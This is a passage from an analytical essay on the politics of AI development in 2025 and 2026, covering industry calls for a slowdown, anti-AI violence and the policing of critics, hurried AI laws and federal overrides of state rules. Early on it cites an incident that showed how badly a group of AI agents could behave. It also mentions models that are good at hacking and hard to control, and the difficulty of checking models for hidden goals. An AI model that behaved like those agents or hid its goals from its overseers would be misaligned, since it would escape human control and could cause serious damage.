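Some of the calls came before the Hugging Face incident, so it cannot be their only cause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on 4 June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Before the incident, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* had also raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as AI came closer to improving itself.

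But the incident probably made the companies act sooner. Altman told reporters that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI was more guarded in August, when it told Forlini and other reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. But in its written announcement, the company cited the incident as one of two developments that had shown the growing risks.

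Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI's help in building its successors had made progress much faster since the summer, and because the incident had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with similar faults could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei did not list public anger among his reasons, and the July signatories did not mention it. Executives may not want to admit that they are responding to political pressure, so their promises are better evidence of their motives than their stated reasons. OpenAI's promises to local communities after the midterms look like an attempt to calm opponents of data centres. The slowdown proposals, by contrast, concern self-improving AI and whether people can monitor it, subjects that few of those opponents raise.

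Judging by the dates, public pressure could have played a larger role in the November proposals than in the earlier calls. The first calls came months before the midterms, though public opinion had already turned against data centres by April. Amodei's outline for a law and OpenAI's proposed limits came less than four weeks after the vote. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that power in Washington was then about to shift and calls for restrictions on AI were growing. Companies that expect new rules have good reason to propose some they can accept.

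Employees' fears probably mattered too. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing both it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI might kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Amodei published his first essay days later. But he had already signed the July statement, so the resignation may have affected the timing of the essay more than his opinion.

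Researchers have influence because companies compete to hire them. Amodei writes that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in those practices. This account flatters Anthropic, but safety concerns could plausibly spread this way without pressure from voters.

### Whether restraint is good for business

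Critics of the July statement suspected large companies of seeking rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Some of the proposals could do that, since a rich company can more easily afford extra monitoring and permanent evaluators. A limit on capability could instead help smaller competitors, because the leading company would have to wait at the limit while others caught up.

Government action had also given companies a commercial reason to want clear rules, because they can plan around a known safety test more easily than a sudden order. Nolan reports that two of Anthropic's models were unavailable for several weeks because of federal export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. Officials had made these decisions with few published rules.

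The companies made some sacrifices to slow down. OpenAI gave up computing power and research time, and Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. It is hard to tell why from one morning's trading, especially since the company had been public for less than two weeks.

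Alex Bores, one of the legislators who asked for a pacing framework, gave another reason for doubt when he accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals in Massachusetts and other states to require outside audits. Any agreed slowdown would need similar checks, because competitors have little reason to trust one another's reports. If Bores is right, OpenAI has called for shared safeguards while opposing a way to enforce them.

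### How voters could help

Voters could make an agreement more likely by pressing officials to permit it and to require every company to join. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, a problem the OpenAI researcher Geoff Penington raised when signing the July statement. Amodei also thinks some kinds of coordination will need government support.

The Trump administration had little interest in a pause. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. The same fear of a rival makes rushing the best choice in Carlsmith's game. American voters may be able to change US policy, but they have much less influence over what their government expects China to do.

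Open support from opponents of data centres could make an agreement harder to reach. Mowshowitz described critics who dismissed the July statement as an alliance with the "anti-datacenter crowd". Some officials and researchers who support a slowdown for technical reasons may avoid backing one publicly if it becomes part of the dispute over data centres.

The effect of public pressure also depends on what the public asks for. A company can respond to general anger by publishing an essay, signing a statement or accepting a short delay that does it little harm. This is harder if voters and legislators demand one specific rule, such as compulsory audits, because the company must then support the rule or be seen to oppose it. So far, public pressure has probably done more to encourage promises than to produce an agreement.

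### What anyone can enforce

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no enforceable limit on how capable a model a company may train or how quickly it may improve one. The rules already in force mostly cover transparency and the release of models:

| Rule or promise | What it covers | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier-safety law | Published safety policies and incident reports | The state |
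| EU rules for general-purpose models | Risk assessments, and the sale of dangerous models in the EU | The European Commission |
| US export controls | Access to particular models | The federal government |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies | Safeguards or pauses at thresholds that each company chooses | The company itself |
| The Paris Call | Outside testing and shared alerts | Nobody |
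| OpenAI's proposed capability limits | Training more capable models | Nobody, because companies have not agreed on a limit |

A company can rewrite its own safety policy, as OpenAI said in August it would. International arrangements are no stricter. Amodei writes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help the two governments avoid a misunderstanding, but it would not slow AI development in either country.

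The evaluators inside Anthropic are the closest thing to an outside check on a promised slowdown. Amodei also says a White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry. Evaluators can verify whether a company keeps its commitments and report incidents, but Anthropic invited them and they have no legal power over its training. If Anthropic started training its next model before January, they might notice but could not stop it.

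## Violence, hurried laws and federal overrides

No law yet limits how fast companies may develop AI, but conflict over AI has already led to disorder. In 2026 people attacked the homes of an AI executive and a local politician. Governments have also acted abruptly, sometimes to restrict AI and sometimes to stop states from restricting it. Whether these events point to a more chaotic takeoff depends on what caused them and whether they affected frontier development.

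### The attacks of April 2026

Early on 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were unhurt, according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. Gibson had recently supported a data centre in his district. The Indianapolis Recorder reported that authorities considered the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident" and that the FBI was helping investigate. Early reports named no suspect, so the note is the main evidence of a motive.

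Four days later, a Molotov cocktail set fire to a gate at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors say the attacker then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside. Nobody was injured. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. The San Francisco District Attorney's *TEXAS MAN CHARGED WITH TWO COUNTS OF ATTEMPTED MURDER* (2026) lists several other felony charges in addition to the attempted murder counts. He also faces federal charges.

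The courts had settled little by the summer. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May (Newsday, 2026). His public defender had already told reporters that he was in a mental health crisis and that prosecutors had overcharged him (AP, 2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that at a July hearing the defence attributed his behaviour to acute psychosis. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Prosecutors say he had written about his opposition to AI companies and was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. Illness and fear of AI could both have played a part.

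Some accounts describe a second attack on Altman two days later. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) reported that two people had shot at his door. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident had nothing to do with Altman. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) said officers had booked two people for negligent discharge of a firearm, and gave no motive. Counting this incident as anti-AI violence probably overstates the total.

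Combs (2026) reports in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* that in June the authorities foiled a plot against an event at the White House, and that the Justice Department named opposition to AI data centres among the motives. Gliha and Freeman (2026) report in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* that by September local officials were receiving threats over data centres and police were arresting residents at public meetings. These arrests are not necessarily evidence of violence, since someone may be arrested at a meeting just for refusing to stop speaking.

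Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, sees the April attacks as part of a gradual rise over about fifteen years. His *A Silent Escalation* (2026) also lists several European cases. Early in 2026, a group called Vulkangruppe burned power cables in Berlin and left thousands of people without electricity. On the night of the Indianapolis shooting, an anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical equipment near Bourges in France, cutting power to arms factories. Some of these attackers oppose industrial technology as a whole, and for them AI is only its newest symbol. Lubrano acknowledges that no worldwide database of such attacks exists and that officials have often misclassified them, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

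There is no sign that any of these attacks slowed frontier development. OpenAI paused some training later in 2026, but it cited the Hugging Face incident and its models' growing hacking ability as the reasons. A lone attacker can frighten people and damage a building, but research continues at many sites across several companies.

### Whether violence costs a movement support

After the firebombing, some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, 2026). Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's online forum, but PauseAI said he had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages over two years. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had flagged one as ambiguous (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). The Soufan Center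 (2026), which studies extremism, noted that PauseAI and many other groups critical of AI had distanced themselves from the attack and from violence in general.

Campaigners had practical as well as moral reasons to do so. In 2020 the social scientists Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six studies of how people react to extreme protests, such as blocking roads or vandalising property. Such protests reduced support for the cause because people considered them immoral and identified less with the protesters. In an earlier experiment by Willer, Feinberg and Brent Simpson, people who read about anti-racist protesters attacking white nationalists became less supportive of the protesters and more supportive of the white nationalists. An attack on an AI executive might similarly increase sympathy for AI companies.

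The same three researchers later found that radicals can help more moderate groups. In two experiments, 2,772 people read about a movement with two factions, one moderate and the other either moderate or radical. They supported the first faction more when the second used radical tactics, because the first looked reasonable by comparison. This effect helps a campaign group only if the public can tell the group apart from the radicals, which is harder when an accused attacker has posted in its forum.

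Evidence from real protests is also mixed. The political scientist Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests after Martin Luther King's assassination in 1968 shifted 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election. Nonviolent protests in the 1960s had moved votes towards the Democrats. But Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that local voters became more willing to fund public schools after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. Voters may see a riot as evidence of a real grievance or as a reason to demand order.

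These studies concern crowds in long-established movements, so they may not apply to a lone attacker in a new one. Public opinion after April shows no obvious backfire. Opposition to data centres was still growing in July, and by early November voters had chosen tighter control in almost every local measure on data centres. The attacks may still have reduced support for the movement, since nobody knows whether opposition would have grown faster without them.

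The ballots also show that most resistance has used ordinary political and legal means. Residents have formed hundreds of local groups, signed petitions, voted and gone to court. Lubrano notes that much of the opposition to data centres has been nonviolent and concerns their social and environmental harms. A few attacks are serious for their victims but do not show that the movement is turning violent.

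### Watching the critics

The authorities' response could create more disorder than the attacks. In June, Sledge and Biddle (2026) reported in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* on a police document showing that Philadelphia officers scan social media for posts against AI data centres, which are protected speech under the First Amendment. In September, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that Anthropic was planning similar monitoring. Anthropic has good reason to look for threats, because a competitor's chief executive has been firebombed. The harm depends on whether its system looks for threats or follows everyone who campaigns against AI.

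Some local councils have also stopped taking public comments at meetings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*. This protects officials from abuse, but residents lose one of their few chances to object before a decision.

Lubrano recommends protecting likely targets, building power grids that can survive the loss of one site, and negotiating with peaceful critics. He warns that ignoring or repressing these critics could drive more people towards extremism and would support the extremists' claim that ordinary politics is useless. Repression would securitise the opposition rather than AI itself. It could make takeoff more dangerous even without further attacks, because researchers and residents who feared being put on a list might stop reporting real problems. The argument is plausible, but the surveillance is too recent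 for anyone to have measured its effects.

### What makes a reaction excessive

Governments may also respond to public anger with a hurried law. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* argues that public pressure is more likely to make AI policy reactive than to improve it, because politicians will follow the public mood. The political scientist Moshe Maor defines policy overreaction as a policy whose benefits don't match its costs to society. Those costs and benefits can be real or only perceived, so a policy may seem excessive to the industry that bears the costs and modest to the people it protects.

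Even a small reaction can also be badly targeted. After several dog attacks in 1991, the British government pushed the Dangerous Dogs Act through Parliament within a few months. The Act banned pit bull terriers and three other types of dog, although dogs of any breed can bite. Hospital admissions for dog bites in England more than doubled between 1998 and 2018. The ban may have prevented some attacks by the banned types, but it did little about dog bites in general.

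An equivalent mistake with AI would be to restrict whichever product was in the news while companies kept developing more dangerous systems. Legislators are more likely to make this mistake when they hurry, because under pressure they tend to use the proposals already available. The jasmi.news essay observes that people now use AI to justify policies they wanted anyway, such as a tax on billionaires or more government control of technology companies.

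It is harder to judge whether a restriction on frontier development is excessive. A halt of several years would be an overreaction if the risk of catastrophe were negligible, but could be well justified if the risk were 20% and safety research were cutting it by two percentage points a year. So people who disagree about the danger will disagree about whether a government has overreacted, even if they agree on the policy's downsides.

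### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy was an early case of an abrupt restriction. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. On 31 March, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI, citing the leak, the lack of age checks, inaccurate information about people, and the use of personal data for training without a clear legal basis. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy in response.

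Less than two weeks later, the authority published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users to confirm their age. It restored the service on 28 April after making most of these changes, and agreed to work on stronger age checks.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. They estimated that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks also rose, so part of the recovery may have come from people evading the block.

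The block was abrupt but fairly orderly. The authority used an existing law, named its conditions and lifted the restriction once OpenAI had met enough of them. People outside Italy also benefited, because OpenAI gave them some of the new privacy controls. But the order did nothing about the dangers of more capable models, which OpenAI could continue training throughout the four-week block.

A regulator could still use this method to stop a dangerous training run, publish the safeguards it wanted and let the run resume once the company had installed them. It would need legal power over training and a way to test the safeguards, neither of which Italy's authority had. Checking a model for hidden goals is also much harder than checking a privacy notice.

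The 2026 US export controls on two of Anthropic's models came closer to frontier development, but like the Italian order, they affected access to finished models, not the training of new ones. Fears about hacking and foreign access also motivated them more than public anger did, so they are weak evidence about what a backlash would produce.

### Laws that legislators later weakened

Legislators have often passed an AI law and then reconsidered it. In May 2024, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a law to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. He asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They could not agree on how, and in August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026. The delay left people with less protection against unfair decisions, but it barely affected takeoff because the law did not restrict the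 development of more capable models.

The European Commission similarly proposed postponing the EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, while the rules for the most capable general-purpose models kept their own timetable. In both places, the postponed rules mainly covered how businesses use AI, and the many companies that had to comply were well organised.

New York's RAISE Act is more relevant to frontier safety. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Governor Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended act dropped the ban on such releases and relies on published safety policies and incident reports. Even the original would not have stopped a company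 from using a dangerous model internally.

Legislators spent months or years on these laws, none of which was a panicked response to a single accident. The later changes came mainly from companies' objections and governors' worries about the effect on business. So far, legislators have harmed frontier safety rules more by weakening them than by rushing them through. A severe warning shot could reverse this pattern by giving legislators a reason to act before companies had time to object.

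### What a federal override would remove

Whether a federal override makes takeoff more dangerous depends on which rules it removes. If the federal government cancelled a county's moratorium on data centres, the supply of AI hardware might grow slightly faster. If it cancelled California's frontier-safety law, the public and state officials would lose information about the most capable models.

Congress made the first recent attempt to override state AI laws in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and systems for ten years. Some members had not noticed the clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, admitted that she would have voted against the bill had she known about it, according to Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

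Left-wing Democrats, unions, religious conservatives and right-wing populists all opposed the clause. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing the power to protect their citizens. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn tried to save the clause by shortening the ban to five years and exempting some laws, but the compromise collapsed after Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and others complained to Blackburn's office. The Senate then voted almost unanimously to remove the clause.

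Three weeks later, on 23 July, Trump signed an order to speed up permits for large data centres. It covers projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, among others, and instructs agencies to simplify environmental reviews and offer federal land. A company still needs local zoning approval to build on private land. The order did not change state safety laws, but it removed a small federal safety condition by cancelling an order President Biden had signed that January. Under Biden's order, companies building AI data centres on federal sites were to help the government assess the security risks of models developed there.

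On 11 December 2025 Trump signed a second order, aimed at state AI laws. It created a team at the Justice Department to sue states, told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. It also asked White House officials to draft a law that would override state rules. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep their zoning powers.

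| Measure | Local limits on data centres | State safety rules for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban in the 2025 budget bill | Mostly unaffected | Blocked |
| July 2025 order on permits | Unaffected on private land | Unaffected |
| December 2025 order on state AI laws | Exempt from the law it asked officials to draft | Open to lawsuits and loss of federal money |
| White House recommendations of March 2026 | States keep zoning powers | Blocked where they regulate AI development |

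The federal government has therefore mostly tried to override safety rules and building limits separately, and has pushed harder against the safety rules. This is worse for safety than overriding only the building limits. A county could keep its moratorium, which hardly slows frontier development, while California could lose the right to see summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally.

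The December order could not cancel any state law by itself. Only Congress can override state laws, directly or by empowering an agency to do so, though courts can strike down laws that conflict with the Constitution or existing federal law. California's law took effect three weeks after the order and was still in force in early December 2026. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week after the order, though the threat of federal action may have made her more eager to match California's weaker rules.

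The midterms made a broad override harder to pass. Such a law would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats gained seats in an election in which candidates of both parties promised tighter rules. But Congress could still make a narrower deal that cancels state laws in exchange for national rules on frontier AI, which Amodei and OpenAI both want. Safety would improve if the national rules covered training and internal use, but get worse if Congress cancelled the state laws and put off writing the replacements.

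### Whether backlash caused the overrides

Local resistance can cause a higher level of government to override it, as happened in Texas with fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. In November 2014, voters in Denton banned fracking within the city. Six months later, Governor Greg Abbott signed a law that stopped Texas cities from imposing such bans.

The federal orders fit this pattern less well. Most Americans still supported building data centres in March 2025, so public hostility cannot explain much of the permitting order in July. Trump would probably have signed it without a backlash, because he had promised faster AI development since the start of his term and signed the order on the day he published his national AI plan.

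Political resistance played a larger part in the December order, if pressure for state laws counts as resistance. The White House complained that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills, and singled out Colorado's law on discrimination. The technology industry wanted one set of national rules, and Trump presented the order as a way to preserve America's lead over its rivals. Futerman expects this kind of reasoning in the "valley of doom". But many of the state bills concerned children, fraud or discrimination, and came from legislators rather than mass protests.

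Public resistance probably influenced the December order's exemptions. Opponents of the ten-year ban had emphasised children's safety and states' rights. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, feared the ban would undo a child-protection law Texas had just passed. The order exempted child safety rules and most data centre rules from the national law it asked officials to draft. Frontier safety rules were not exempted, perhaps because fewer voters knew about them. A backlash can therefore protect the limits people care about without protecting those that matter most to takeoff.

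State governments could override local moratoria. In 2023 Illinois stopped its counties from banning wind and solar farms, and Michigan let a state commission approve large projects that local governments had blocked. A governor who wanted the tax revenue from data centres could try something similar. But in 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had sided with the industry on fracking, halted new grid connections for data centres across the state. Voters in both parties were hostile to data centres, so governors had less to gain from an override.

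### Secrecy, military sites and other countries

Public resistance could also push AI development beyond public oversight instead of stopping it. Companies might keep their best models secret, move research into military programmes or build in countries with weaker rules. All of this has happened to some extent, but much of it began before the backlash.

OpenAI and Anthropic have kept powerful models internal because the models are good at hacking and hard to control, and because of competition. Neither company has given public anger as a reason. The secrecy in local disputes is different, with officials signing agreements not to reveal who is behind a proposed data centre. Developers were using these agreements before opposition surged in 2026, and residents who discovered them helped to provoke the opposition. Some developers may now want even more secrecy, since publicity gives opponents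 time to organise.

The US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the summer of 2025, before most Americans had turned against data centres. The contracts paid for military uses of AI, not for hiding frontier research from voters. Plans to build abroad also came before the shift in opinion. OpenAI and its partners announced a giant data centre campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, attracted by cheap energy and government support. Record construction in North America suggests that opposition has not yet forced companies to leave.

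A stronger backlash could push frontier developers onto federal land. If Texas and several other large states stopped approving data centres for years, that land would become more attractive because local zoning often does not apply there. The July 2025 order already requires the Defense Department to look for suitable sites on military bases. Developers that moved there would be harder for state inspectors, journalists and protesters to reach, and the federal government would be their landlord and customer as well as their overseer.
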